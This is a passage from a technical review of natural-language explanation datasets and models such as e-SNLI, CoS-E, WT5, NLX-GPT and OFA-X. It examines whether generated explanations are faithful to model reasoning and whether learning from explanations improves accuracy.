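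Together the filters discarded about 24% of the training pairs, but a quarter of the remaining explanations were poor. For the validation and test data, the researchers paid workers to label the neutral pairs again and write new explanations, and 39% of those labels changed. Some pairs have no clear answer even for careful readers. When three of the researchers labelled 100 pairs independently, all three agreed on only 54. It was unclear from one photograph, for example, whether a man was "leering" at a woman.

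Outside raters judged the finished dataset more favourably, finding that 82.8% of its explanations justified the answer at least weakly, compared with 87.9% for VCR and 91.4% for VQA-X. Merging therefore produced a very large dataset cheaply, but with somewhat lower-quality explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that people edit automatically collected explanations rather than only filter them.

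### Justifying a label and explaining a model

Even a dataset without errors would provide little information about how a particular model works. As Wiegreffe and Marasović put it, the explanations answer the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?" The answer depends on the input and the label but not on any model.

The datasets also explain only the correct labels, but a model trained on them will sometimes choose a wrong label and have to explain that choice. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest collecting explanations for the other labels too. They knew of no free-text dataset that did so.

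Some of the writers were explaining their own decisions. The VCR workers wrote the answers they justified, and radiologists explain their own diagnoses. For e-SNLI, CoS-E, VQA-X and ACT-X, workers defended a label they were given. The CoS-E instructions asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", although the "predicted output" was the correct answer from the dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that if a worker doubts the label, the explanation may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person where possible. The explanation would then be a better account of that person's decision, but it still would not explain the model's decision.

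The gap is widest in BDD-X, where a worker explains the actions of a human driver and a neural network then learns from the explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' sentences are rationalisations, and that there is no real ground truth for the network's explanations because no human can explain "what the vehicle controller was thinking". They argue that the visible evidence still reveals the typical causes of human driving, as when a right-turn sign explains why the driver turned right.

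This defence is reasonable when the sentences are treated as accounts of drivers, but weaker when a network learns to repeat them. A network might learn to brake when it sees the brake lights of the car in front, while the worker writes that the traffic light is red. Since the two usually occur together, the explanation would sound right in most videos, but the network might not brake for a red light on an empty road. Kim and colleagues try to reduce such mismatches by making the explanation depend on the parts of the image that the controller uses.

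Abzianidze proposes using proofs from LangPro, a program for natural language inference, as explanations because they record how the program made its decision. LangPro tests an entailment by searching for a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false. If every possibility ends in a contradiction, it has proved the entailment, and the proof lists the steps it took. Abzianidze estimates that existing datasets could yield at least 20,000 such proofs. But a neural network that learned to write them would imitate LangPro's reasoning and might reach its own answers in another way.

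### Tasks whose reasons people do not know

For some tasks, people cannot reliably justify even the correct answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the examples of deception detection and predicting whether an offender will reoffend, which people may struggle to explain even after intensive training. A worker who was told that a defendant had reoffended could easily write that the defendant had several earlier convictions, but would not know why this defendant reoffended when others with the same record did not. A model trained on such explanations would learn what people accept as a reason, which may have little to do with what predicts the outcome.

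CoS-E has a milder form of the problem. For many questions, workers explained the answer by ruling out the other choices. Rajani and colleagues took this as a sign that even people find the questions hard to reason about. Ruling out alternatives is a legitimate way to choose an answer, but such explanations give a model little of the common-sense knowledge the dataset was meant to supply.

### Explanations written or selected by models

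Some newer datasets use models for work that crowd workers used to do. *ChartQA-X* (Hegde, Fazli and Seifi, 2025) provides explanations for 28,299 questions about charts. One question is whether the two shortest bars add up to more than the longest. The explanation adds 9.17 and 9.29 to get 18.46 and compares this with 15.01.

To make the dataset, the researchers gave the chart, its data table, the question and the correct answer to six models, including GPT-4o. Each model wrote a step-by-step explanation. A program scored these on nine measures, such as grammar and consistency, and picked the explanation with the highest weighted total. The other five models then voted on whether it was correct. If most rejected it, the explanation with the next-highest score went through the same check.

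The two measures called "faithfulness" carried 35% of the total weight. They compare the explanation with the text of the task, so they can detect an explanation that strays from the question, but they do not test whether it matches how the model reached an answer. The models were given the correct answer and did not have to reach one themselves, so their explanations justify a label, as those in e-SNLI do.

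In a small test, five people wrote explanations and then compared human and model explanations without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's in 68 of 100 cases. People agreed with the models' verdicts on correctness in only 76 of 100 cases, so the automatic check is far from reliable. Models that tend to make the same mistakes could also mark each other's wrong explanations as correct, whereas crowd workers are unlikely to all make the same careless mistakes.

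Models can also add to existing explanations. *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference* (Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and Gottschalk, 2025) extends datasets that gave one reason per image, such as "large round eyes" for a cat. The creators of those datasets had found the images by searching the web for the category together with the reason. Rasekh and colleagues used an object detector, under human supervision, to look for other typical features in each image, which raised the average to about three reasons. The detector can show that a feature is visible, but not that it matters to a classifier's decision.

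Model-written explanations make large datasets cheaper to build, and the ChartQA-X results suggest that readers may prefer them to human-written ones. With a model, unlike with crowd workers, researchers could also get an answer first, ask for an explanation of it, and then change the input to test whether the explanation holds. They could build a dataset from the explanations that pass, including explanations of wrong answers. ChartQA-X instead supplied the correct answers in advance and selected explanations that justified them well.

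## Training a model to answer and to explain

In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues had descriptions of birds to train on but no explanations. A network that imitates descriptions learns to mention what is visible in a photograph, but not to pick out the features that distinguish the species. They therefore trained their network to write sentences that both fit the photograph and contained enough information to identify the species.

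### Sentences that fit the image and the species

The network received features extracted from the photograph I, together with the name of the species C, and generated a sentence one word at a time. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is. The relevance loss is

L_R = −(1/N) Σ Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, I, C),

where the sums run over N human descriptions and the words w in each. It is small when the network assigns a high probability to each next word that the human writer used.

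For the discriminative loss, the network generates a sentence w̃ of its own. A separate classifier, which sees the sentence but not the photograph, then estimates the probability that it describes the correct species. This probability is the reward, R(w̃) = p(C | w̃). The full training objective is to minimise

L_R − λ E[R(w̃)],

where E is the average over the sentences that the network might generate and λ sets how much the reward counts.

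Ordinary training cannot handle the second term directly. It works by calculating how a tiny change to the network would change the loss, but drawing words at random breaks that calculation. The researchers used a standard method called REINFORCE, which relies on the identity

∇E[R(w̃)] = E[R(w̃) ∇ log p(w̃)].

In practice, the network generates a sentence, the classifier scores it, and training makes the sentence more likely in proportion to its score.

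Hendricks and colleagues compared five versions of the network to see what each component contributed. One measure, CIDEr, scores a sentence's overlap with human descriptions of the same photograph and gives more weight to unusual phrases. Another, the species rank, is the position of the correct species when a program ranks all 200 species by how closely their human descriptions match the sentence. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs from best (1) to worst (5).

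| Version | Input | Discriminative loss | CIDEr | Species rank | Experts' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Species | No | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Description | Photograph | No | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Explanation without the discriminative loss | Both | No | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Explanation without the species | Photograph | Yes | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Full explanation | Both | Yes | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

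The full version did best on every measure. For a bronzed cowbird, it mentioned the red eye, whereas the description version mentioned only a black bird with a short bill. The experts preferred the full version only slightly, since its average rank was close to the 3 that random ranking would give. They ranked the version without the species last, although it had the second-highest CIDEr score.

The sentence classifier identified the species from 59% of the full version's explanations, but from only 22% of the human descriptions it had not been trained on. The explanations may name more distinctive features, but the training also rewarded any wording that helped the classifier identify the species.

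The explanations depended on the species label as well as the photograph. When the researchers labelled a photograph of a cliff swallow "painted bunting", a colourful species, the explanation included colours that were not in the picture. A network given a wrong label may therefore produce false evidence for it.

### Answer first, explanation second

With e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues could train on human explanations directly. Their predict-then-explain model works in four steps:

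1. A network reads the premise and the hypothesis and turns each into a list of 4,096 numbers, u and v.
2. It joins these into a longer list, f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v], where the last two parts are the differences and products of the corresponding numbers.
3. A classifier uses f to predict entailment, contradiction or neutral.
4. A second network uses f to write an explanation, with the label as its first word. In training this is the correct label, and in use it is the classifier's prediction.

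The researchers trained all the parts together with the joint loss

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation.

The explanation loss adds up the errors on every word, so it is much larger than the label loss. The weight α keeps it from dominating. The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the most accurate labels on validation data.

The model labelled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same model trained without explanations, so learning to explain barely reduced its accuracy. But its explanations were poor. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete reasons. The explanations for the 80 correctly labelled pairs scored 34.68% for correctness.

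This design does little to tie the explanation to the decision. Both are computed from f, but the classifier can rely on one part of f while the second network relies on another. The second network also receives the label as input, so it only has to produce text that supports that label.

### Explanation first, answer second

Camburu and colleagues thought it more natural to find the explanation before deciding on a label. In their explain-then-predict model, one network reads the two sentences and writes an explanation without being given a label. A separately trained network then reads only the explanation and predicts the label. They also built a version with attention, a mechanism that lets the first network look back at individual words in the premise and hypothesis as it writes.

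| Model | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | None written |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

When the model explained before answering, its accuracy fell by more than two percentage points, but many more of its explanations were correct. Camburu and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy was a reasonable trade for more confidence that a correct label came from the right reasons.

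However, the models differed in more than the order of label and explanation. The researchers chose settings for the predict-then-explain model based on the accuracy of its labels, but chose settings for the explain-then-predict models based on the quality of their explanations. Attention alone accounts for more than 14 points of the improvement. The experiment therefore does not show that writing the explanation first improves the explanation.

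The explain-then-predict design also assumes that an explanation alone is enough to determine the label. Camburu and colleagues give a counterexample, "A woman is a person." If the premise is "A woman is in the park", this sentence can explain both why "A person is in the park" is an entailment and why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction. A network given only the explanation cannot determine which label is right.

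Such cases are rare in e-SNLI. A classifier given only the human explanations picked the correct label 96.83% of the time, which makes the design workable. But people tend to word their explanations differently for each label. For instance, they write that one thing "doesn't mean" another for neutral pairs, and that two things cannot happen "at the same time" for contradictions. A classifier could learn these phrases and ignore the reason.

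One of the paper's examples shows how this might happen. The premise is that three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside one. The first network wrote that the fact that the firemen "are putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues scored this garbled explanation as wrong, but the second network still chose the correct label, neutral, which it could have done from the words "doesn't imply" alone.

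If the wording gives away the label, the first network has in effect chosen the label before it finishes the explanation. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) reports this objection from several critics, who find it odd to write an explanation before deciding what to explain. The network must first predict a label implicitly, and the design doesn't require the explanation to describe how it did so. The same paper found that explanations were a better guide to the correct label when models produced them together with the label than when models wrote them first.

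Unlike the predict-then-explain design, the explain-then-predict design guarantees that the label depends on the text of the explanation. But the label may depend only on a phrase that signals it, not on the reason given.

Another argument for answering first is practical. In *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) point out that an explain-then-predict model can be only as good as its explanation generator, which needs a large and expensive dataset. They argue that predict-then-explain models need fewer explanations and less training.

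### Pretrained language models

The e-SNLI models had to learn to write English from the explanations themselves. From about 2018, researchers could instead start with a pretrained language model, which had already learned to write from a large body of text, and fine-tune it (train it further) on a particular task. Narang, Roberts and colleagues did this in *WT5?!* (2020) with Google's T5, which treats every task as turning one text into another. WT5 is short for "Why, T5?"

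The method uses a single model to classify and to explain. Given "sentiment:" followed by a film review, the model outputs only a label, such as "negative". If the word "explain" comes first, it outputs a label and an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible." Some training examples include explanations and others only labels, so the model can learn from a dataset in which few examples have explanations.

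WT5 is still a predict-then-explain model, because it generates its output from left to right. It writes the answer before the explanation, so the explanation can't change the answer.

The larger version of WT5, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of the e-SNLI test pairs correctly. Five raters judged whether each of 100 explanations supported the predicted label, and the majority accepted 90% of them, compared with 78% of the human explanations in the dataset. For CoS-E, the error-ridden set of common-sense explanations, the majority accepted 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the human ones.

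Narang and colleagues then removed most of the explanations from the training data but kept all the labels. With only 100 explanations, WT5 still had a higher BLEU (word-overlap) score on e-SNLI than the original e-SNLI models had with the full dataset. On CoS-E, 100 explanations worked about as well as all of them. But performance at highlighting passages in film reviews fell to nearly zero with 100 examples.

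The ability to explain also carried over to new datasets. The researchers trained WT5 on explanations from e-SNLI and only labels from MultiNLI, which covers many more kinds of text. Raters accepted 82% of its explanations for MultiNLI. When Camburu and colleagues tried their predict-then-explain model on MultiNLI, only 1.92% of its explanations for correct labels were right. The comparison is loose, because their model had not seen any MultiNLI labels and they graded the explanations themselves, but many of that model's explanations were nonsense.

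WT5 could explain some answers to common-sense questions when trained on explanations only for sentence pairs, though not reliably. For a question about where one can get a bass fiddle, one explanation of the answer "music store" was "A bass fiddle is an instrument."

Narang and colleagues acknowledge that WT5 offers only "a surface-level improvement of interpretability". The model might make up a plausible explanation instead of describing what caused its answer. They compare this to people, who also explain their judgements without being able to observe how they reached them.

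### Explaining answers about images

The next models applied the same approach to images. *e-ViL* introduced e-UG, which combines two pretrained models. UNITER, which processes images and text together, answers the question. GPT-2, a language model, then writes the explanation using UNITER's representation of the image and question, the text of the question, and the predicted answer.

In *e-ViL*, raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). They rated only explanations of correct answers. Across three datasets, e-UG averaged 68.5, compared with 79.3 for human explanations. An earlier model, RVT, came second with 62.8, although its only information about the image was a list of detected objects. The researchers took this to suggest that GPT-2 can learn to write convincing explanations with little reference to the image. Raters found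 that 15.9% of e-UG's explanations were untrue to the image and 25% did not sufficiently justify the answer.

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, objected that in such a system the model that explains is independent of the model that answers. Their own system uses a single language model, a smaller version of GPT-2, to write both. It receives an encoded image and a question such as "Is it raining?" and continues with "yes because the ground is wet and people are using umbrellas". The training loss treats the answer and the explanation as one sequence of words,

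L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

The system runs about 15 times faster than e-UG. On VQA-X, which has questions about photographs, raters gave its explanations a score of 83.2, against 71.5 for e-UG. But on e-SNLI-VE, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of a picture, its explanations scored slightly lower than e-UG's (67.4 against 68.9) and its accuracy was clearly lower (73.9% against 79.5%).

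Sammani and colleagues describe NLX-GPT's explanations as connected to the reasoning behind its answers. Using one model for both makes this connection possible but does not prove it exists, because the model writes the answer first and could use different internal computations to produce the explanation.

They tested the explanations by giving another language model the question and the explanation, without the answer, and having it predict the answer. For example, it could infer "giraffe" from a mention of a long neck and black spots. On VQA-X, it recovered 77.8% of the answers from the generated explanations and 86.4% from human ones. On e-SNLI-VE, it recovered 73.4% and 93.1% respectively. Like the bird classifier and the e-SNLI classifier, this test shows whether the explanation points to the answer, so a rationalisation written after the fact would pass it just as easily.

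Another of their tests can reveal explanations that ignore the image. The researchers kept the question or hypothesis fixed, replaced the image with several similar ones, and measured how alike the explanations were. With five images, the average similarity was 48 out of 100 for VQA-X and 67 for e-SNLI-VE. High similarity may mean the model is repeating a stock explanation for the text, though similar explanations can also be correct for similar images.

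In *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) then created OFA-X by fine-tuning OFA, a model pretrained on a wide range of image and language tasks. OFA-X also writes the answer, the word "because" and an explanation, and it has no special components added for any of the datasets.

| Source of the explanations | VQA-X rating | e-SNLI-VE rating |
|---|---|---|
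| e-UG | 71.5 | 68.9 |
| NLX-GPT | 83.2 | 67.4 |
| OFA-X | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| People, as rated in the *e-ViL* study | 84.5 | 76.2 |
| People, as rated in the OFA-X study | 89.9 | 85.0 |

The raters in the OFA-X study also scored human explanations more generously, so part of OFA-X's lead over the other models may come from the raters. The study's direct comparison between OFA-X's explanations and human ones is more reliable. On VQA-X, raters preferred OFA-X's explanation in 43.9% of cases and the human one in 31.1%, with no preference in the rest. They also preferred OFA-X on e-SNLI-VE, but on VCR, which has harder questions about film scenes, they preferred the human explanations by 53.4% to 26.4%.

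Plüster and colleagues see their own success as a reason for concern. They urge researchers to prioritize measuring faithfulness, because the ratings measure only plausibility.

### A few examples instead of a dataset

By 2021, researchers were asking whether a model needed a dataset of explanations. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) limited themselves to 48 training examples for each of four tasks, including natural language inference and spotting which of two sentences makes less sense. They fine-tuned versions of T5 on these examples. With GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, they instead put between 28 and 45 of the examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues.

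Raters scored the explanations of correct answers on the same scale as in *e-ViL*. GPT-3 averaged 50.6 and the best fine-tuned model 43.4, both far below the 76.3 for human explanations. Larger models wrote more convincing explanations on every task. Entailment was the hardest label to explain, as it had been for the crowd workers who wrote e-SNLI.

A model's ability to answer did not predict how well it could explain. When picking out the less sensible sentence, the best fine-tuned model was right 89% of the time and GPT-3 74%, but GPT-3's explanations scored higher, at 42.2 compared with 33.4.

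Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, separated explaining from answering completely by giving GPT-3 the correct answer and having it write only the explanation. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 examples. When the examples came from CoS-E, GPT-3 reproduced "rivers flow trough valleys", a sentence that appears hundreds of times in that dataset. The researchers then wrote 115 better explanations and drew the prompt examples from those.

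| Dataset | Preferred GPT-3, prompted with crowd workers' explanations | Preferred GPT-3, prompted with the researchers' explanations | Preferred the human explanation in the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% | 78.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% | 45.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% | 40.7% | 49.6% |

ECQA contains more careful explanations than CoS-E for the same kind of common-sense questions. When given good examples, GPT-3 matched the crowd workers on ECQA and came close on e-SNLI. Its explanations were grammatical and usually true, but they often added no new information or did not support the label. All three raters found the explanation acceptable for only 46.3% of the common-sense questions and 31.5% of the e-SNLI sentence pairs.

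GPT-3 often did better with several attempts. When the researchers generated five explanations per case, at least one satisfied all three raters in 79.5% of the common-sense cases and 51.2% of the sentence pairs. They then trained a filter on the raters' verdicts to select good explanations. With this method, crowd workers judged explanations instead of writing them, which is faster and cheaper.

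Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that GPT-3 could write competitive explanations of correct answers to questions it had answered wrongly. GPT-3 had not reached those answers itself, so the explanations cannot have been faithful accounts of its reasoning. A model therefore only needs to find a good argument for a given answer to explain it convincingly.

Current models explain their answers on request, often without any examples in the prompt. They have presumably learned to do so from the many explanations in their general training text. This has largely removed one of the four challenges that Camburu and Akata listed in 2021, the cost of collecting explanations to train on.

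It is still hard to make explanations faithful, to evaluate them automatically, and to explain answers when nobody knows the reasons for them. Even human judges may disagree about an explanation. Marasović and colleagues measured judges' agreement on GPT-3's explanations of common-sense answers at 0.12, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

### Changing the order in newer models

A prompt can now set whether a model gives its explanation or its answer first, so researchers can compare the two orders in the same model. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, using two models that process images and text, Qwen-2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Each has about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The prompts differed only in the order they set. The researchers measured accuracy,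 and they also measured consistency, the share of cases in which both orders gave the same answer.

Before fine-tuning, the order in which a model answered and explained could matter a great deal. On the contradictions in e-SNLI-VE, Qwen scored 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. LLaVA did better when it answered first, scoring 75.6 rather than 62.4. On easy questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset that requires general knowledge about a scene, the order changed each model's score by less than two percentage points. Qwen did better on the hard questions when it explained first, but there were only 70 of these, and the gap of 4.3 points amounts to three questions.

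Some large differences in accuracy between explaining first and answering first came from a preference for one image position rather than better reasoning. In the Winoground test, the model had to match a caption to one of two similar images. When the first image was correct, Qwen was right 71.5% of the time if it explained first and 42.5% if it answered first. When the second image was correct, the figures were 55.5% and 82.5%. The average was 63.5% for explaining first and 62.5% for answering first, so explaining first mostly changed which image Qwen tended to choose.

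If an explanation guides a model's answer, writing it first should sometimes change the answer. This casts doubt on Liang and colleagues' argument that the order should make little difference if explanations reflect the model's reasoning. High consistency can also mean that the explanation has no influence on the answer. In Winoground, LLaVA almost always chose the first image, whether it answered or explained first. When the second image was correct, its answers were 98.7% consistent and 0.8% accurate.

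The researchers then fine-tuned the models on both orders, using the same explanations for each. On e-SNLI-VE, the answers from the two orders now agreed much more often, and both models did slightly better on all three labels when they answered first. In 2018, the e-SNLI model that answered first had also given more accurate labels than the one that explained first. According to the paper's abstract, explaining first needs larger models to work reliably, but the researchers did not include any in the experiment.

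Format may also account for some of the differences before fine-tuning. When Qwen explained first, it more often gave answers that the scoring program could not read, or answered that none of the options was correct. Fine-tuning largely fixed these problems, but the explanations still did not always fit the answers. For example, when asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for, the fine-tuned LLaVA correctly answered "air traffic" but then explained that they were shuttles for transporting passengers.

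## Whether learning from explanations makes models better

Camburu and Akata claim that explanations carry "much more signal than a single label". A model that used this signal might be more accurate on the kind of data it was trained on, lose less accuracy on data from another source, or rely less on accidental patterns, such as the frequent use of "sleeping" in SNLI's false hypotheses. One improvement doesn't guarantee the others. For instance, a model that stops using an accidental pattern may score lower on a test set that contains it.

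### What training on e-SNLI changed

Training on the e-SNLI explanations did not make the predict-then-explain model's labels more accurate. Camburu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations had improved the part of the model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. If these numbers represent the sentence's meaning well, a simple classifier given only these numbers should do well at other tasks.

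The researchers trained such classifiers for ten tasks and compared three versions of the network. One had learned from labels alone and another from labels and explanations. The third had learned to label the pairs and to reproduce the premise and hypothesis, which controlled for the effect of learning to generate text. Over five training runs, the version with explanations differed significantly from the labels-only version on five tasks:

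| Task | Labels only | Labels and copying | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polarity (accuracy) | 88.46% | 88.16% | 88.78% |
| Paraphrase detection (F1 score) | 82.74 | 82.48 | 83.24 |
| Relatedness of two sentences (correlation) | 0.887 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of two sentences (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Subjectivity (accuracy) | 92.46% | 91.72% | 92.14% |

Explanations helped slightly on the first four and hurt slightly on the last. Copying was significantly worse than labels alone on six of the ten tasks, so the gains probably came from the content of the explanations.

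Transfer to new datasets barely improved. Without further training, accuracy rose from 53.27% to 53.54% on SICK-E, another natural language inference dataset, and from 57.00% to 57.16% on MultiNLI. Both differences are smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

To test how far a network could rely on accidental patterns in the data, Camburu and colleagues gave it only the hypothesis from each pair. It chose the correct label for 66 of the first 100 test pairs, but a similar network that wrote explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100 for their correctness. A correct explanation is therefore much harder to produce from such patterns than a correct label. But this does not show that training on explanations changes how a model chooses its labels.

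### Gains on common-sense questions

Camburu and Akata's main evidence that learning from explanations improves accuracy comes from Rajani and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions with three options. One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the answer was "have fun". BERT, a pretrained language model, answered 63.8% of 950 validation questions correctly. With human explanations provided during training but not during the test, it answered 65.5% correctly, or about 16 more questions.

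A system with two models produced the larger gain. GPT, an early OpenAI language model, learned from the human explanations how to write its own without being told the answer. BERT then read GPT's explanations during both training and testing, and reached 72.6%.

Explanations can raise accuracy just by revealing the answer, which 58% of the human ones contained. BERT reached 89.8% with human explanations available during the test, and 84.5% even with the questions removed. Rajani and colleagues called this an unfair setting, because the writers had seen the answers. When they used only explanations that shared no words with any of the options, accuracy was 67.6%. This was still above the baseline, though a writer who knows the answer can hint at it without naming it.

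GPT's explanations cannot have leaked the answer in this way. But they gave BERT a second model's prediction, which might have helped even without any reasons attached. BERT also depended heavily on the explanations. When the researchers replaced 50 of them with misleading ones, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%.

The large gain disappeared on a harder, five-option version of the test. BERT scored 56.7% alone, 58.2% after training on human explanations, and 55.7% with GPT's explanations. GPT's explanations also slightly lowered accuracy on two other datasets, from 84.2% to 83.6% on predicting the next scene of a video and from 89.8% to 89.5% on choosing the ending of a story.

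### When an explanation adds information

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, noted that four earlier studies had trained models to write explanations without improving their answers. They instead gave a model explanations to read. For a new input x, their system retrieves k explanations of similar training examples and combines the resulting predictions:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) p(e | x),

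where the sum runs over the retrieved explanations e, and p(e | x) is the weight that the retriever gives each one. The system never retrieves an explanation written for x itself, which could give away the answer.

They tested this on an artificial task in which the model labels a sequence of 20 numbers. The first number stands for a hidden rule about two pairs of numbers. For example, 962 stands for a rule about (80, 40) and (17, 27). The second number determines which pair matters. If it is 1, the correct label depends on whether the sequence has more 80s than 40s. The explanation for this sequence is the list (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The task had 500 such rules, with ten training sequences for each. The model's accuracy was below 65% without explanations and above 98% with them. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations gave an accuracy of 87%.

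The same method produced no significant gain on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between people or things named in a sentence. With all of e-SNLI, accuracy was 91.06% without retrieved explanations and 91.41% with them. Hase and Bansal suggest that these datasets fail at least one of six conditions:

1. The explanation helps the model infer something useful that it could not infer as well from the input alone.
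2. Some easily computed feature links explanations to new inputs, as the number 962 does.
3. Explanations of old examples are relevant to new ones.
4. The model can learn what the explanations mean.
5. The classifier works reasonably well before training of the retriever begins.
6. The retriever works reasonably well before training of the classifier begins.

e-SNLI may be weak on the third condition. For example, "Not all babies are blonde" explains one sentence pair well but is of little use for a pair about a truck.

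Hase and Bansal also tested whether explanations could stop a model from relying on an accidental pattern. In this test's training data, the irrelevant pair of numbers always pointed to the same label as the relevant pair. The model did not learn to ignore the irrelevant pair, even when the explanations listed only the relevant one. A person would read such an explanation as an instruction to count those two numbers, but the model received it only as two more numbers at the end of a sequence.

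### Explanations that settle an ambiguity

Explanations did settle a similar ambiguity in an experiment in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021). A program moved around a simulated room and learned by trial and reward (reinforcement learning), earning a reward for choosing the odd one out among several objects. During training, the correct object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so any of the three would identify it. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

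Programs trained on reward alone mostly chose by colour. Other programs also had to predict an explanation that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. In the test, these programs chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had never favoured it over the others. This is direct evidence that explanations can determine which of several equally successful patterns a program relies on.

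Two differences may account for the contrast with Hase and Bansal's result. Lampinen and colleagues' programs had to produce the explanations, and merely reading them did not help. The colours, shapes and textures also appeared in new combinations each round, so a program could learn which word went with which property.

Explanations also made hard tasks learnable. In tasks set in a three-dimensional room, programs trained without explanations performed near chance, while those trained with them succeeded more than 90% of the time. Explanations taken from unrelated situations did not help. But a computer generated all the explanations, so they were always correct and consistent in form, unlike sentences written by crowd workers.

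### Explanations in the prompt

Large language models can also learn from solved examples in the prompt, without further training. This is called in-context learning. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from several sources for use in such prompts. It tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B on six tasks. Each prompt had six examples, chosen from questions the model had got wrong without any examples.

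Some prompts gave only the answers to the six examples. Others added explanations written by people, by the model itself, or by an outside model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini). Human explanations were available for only two tasks. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models, with examples chosen at random from the missed questions. The last column shows accuracy with a prompt that gave no examples but asked the model to reason step by step.

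| Task | Answers only | Own explanations | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% | 75.6% |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% | 75.2% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
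| Judging causes in stories | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% | 80.9% |

Explanations from other models raised accuracy by more than 20 points on the sarcasm and logic tasks. On the other tasks, their effect ranged from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 11.6 points. Human explanations lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on ECQA and raised it by 0.2 points on e-SNLI. The models' own explanations lowered their accuracy on four of the six tasks.

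Part of the large gains probably comes from the models' own reasoning, because the prompts with explanations also called for an explanation of the new answer. On sarcasm and logic, step-by-step reasoning without examples already did much better than examples with only answers. Explanations from the outside models added another five to eleven points.

The content of the explanations did matter. Dhaini and colleagues kept the examples but paired each with an explanation written for another example of the same task. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 to 10.2 points, depending on who had written the explanations. With explanations from a different task, it fell by 7.5 points.

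### Whether faithful explanations helped more

Dhaini and colleagues also scored the models' own explanations for faithfulness, using two automatic measures. One averages three tests. The other edits an explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. The researchers then built prompts from the examples whose explanations scored highest or lowest and compared them with prompts built from randomly chosen examples.

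| Explanations chosen | Change in accuracy, first measure | Change in accuracy, second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Most faithful | +1.0 points | +0.9 points |
| Least faithful | −3.5 points | −4.1 points |

The small apparent benefit of faithfulness in these averages comes from a few extreme results. On the second measure, the least faithful explanations lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 38.3 points. On the other five tasks they raised it by an average of 2.8 points, more than the 1.1 points gained from the most faithful ones. Even in mathematics, choosing the most faithful explanations by this measure raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 37.1 points but lowered Mistral-7B's by 40.5.

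The two measures disagreed about roughly half of the explanations, so at least one of them is a poor guide to faithfulness. The test was also indirect, because the models had originally answered these examples wrongly and the researchers had them write new explanations for the correct answers. A high score could show that the model's answer followed the text of the explanation, but not that the text described how the model had reached its original answer. The study therefore gives little reason to expect more faithful explanations to be better teaching material.

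### Learning from a larger model's explanations

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of one or more "teacher" models, which are usually larger. For each input, the teacher writes an answer together with its reasoning, and the student trains to reproduce both, word by word. The aim is a model that is cheaper to run but keeps some of the teacher's ability.

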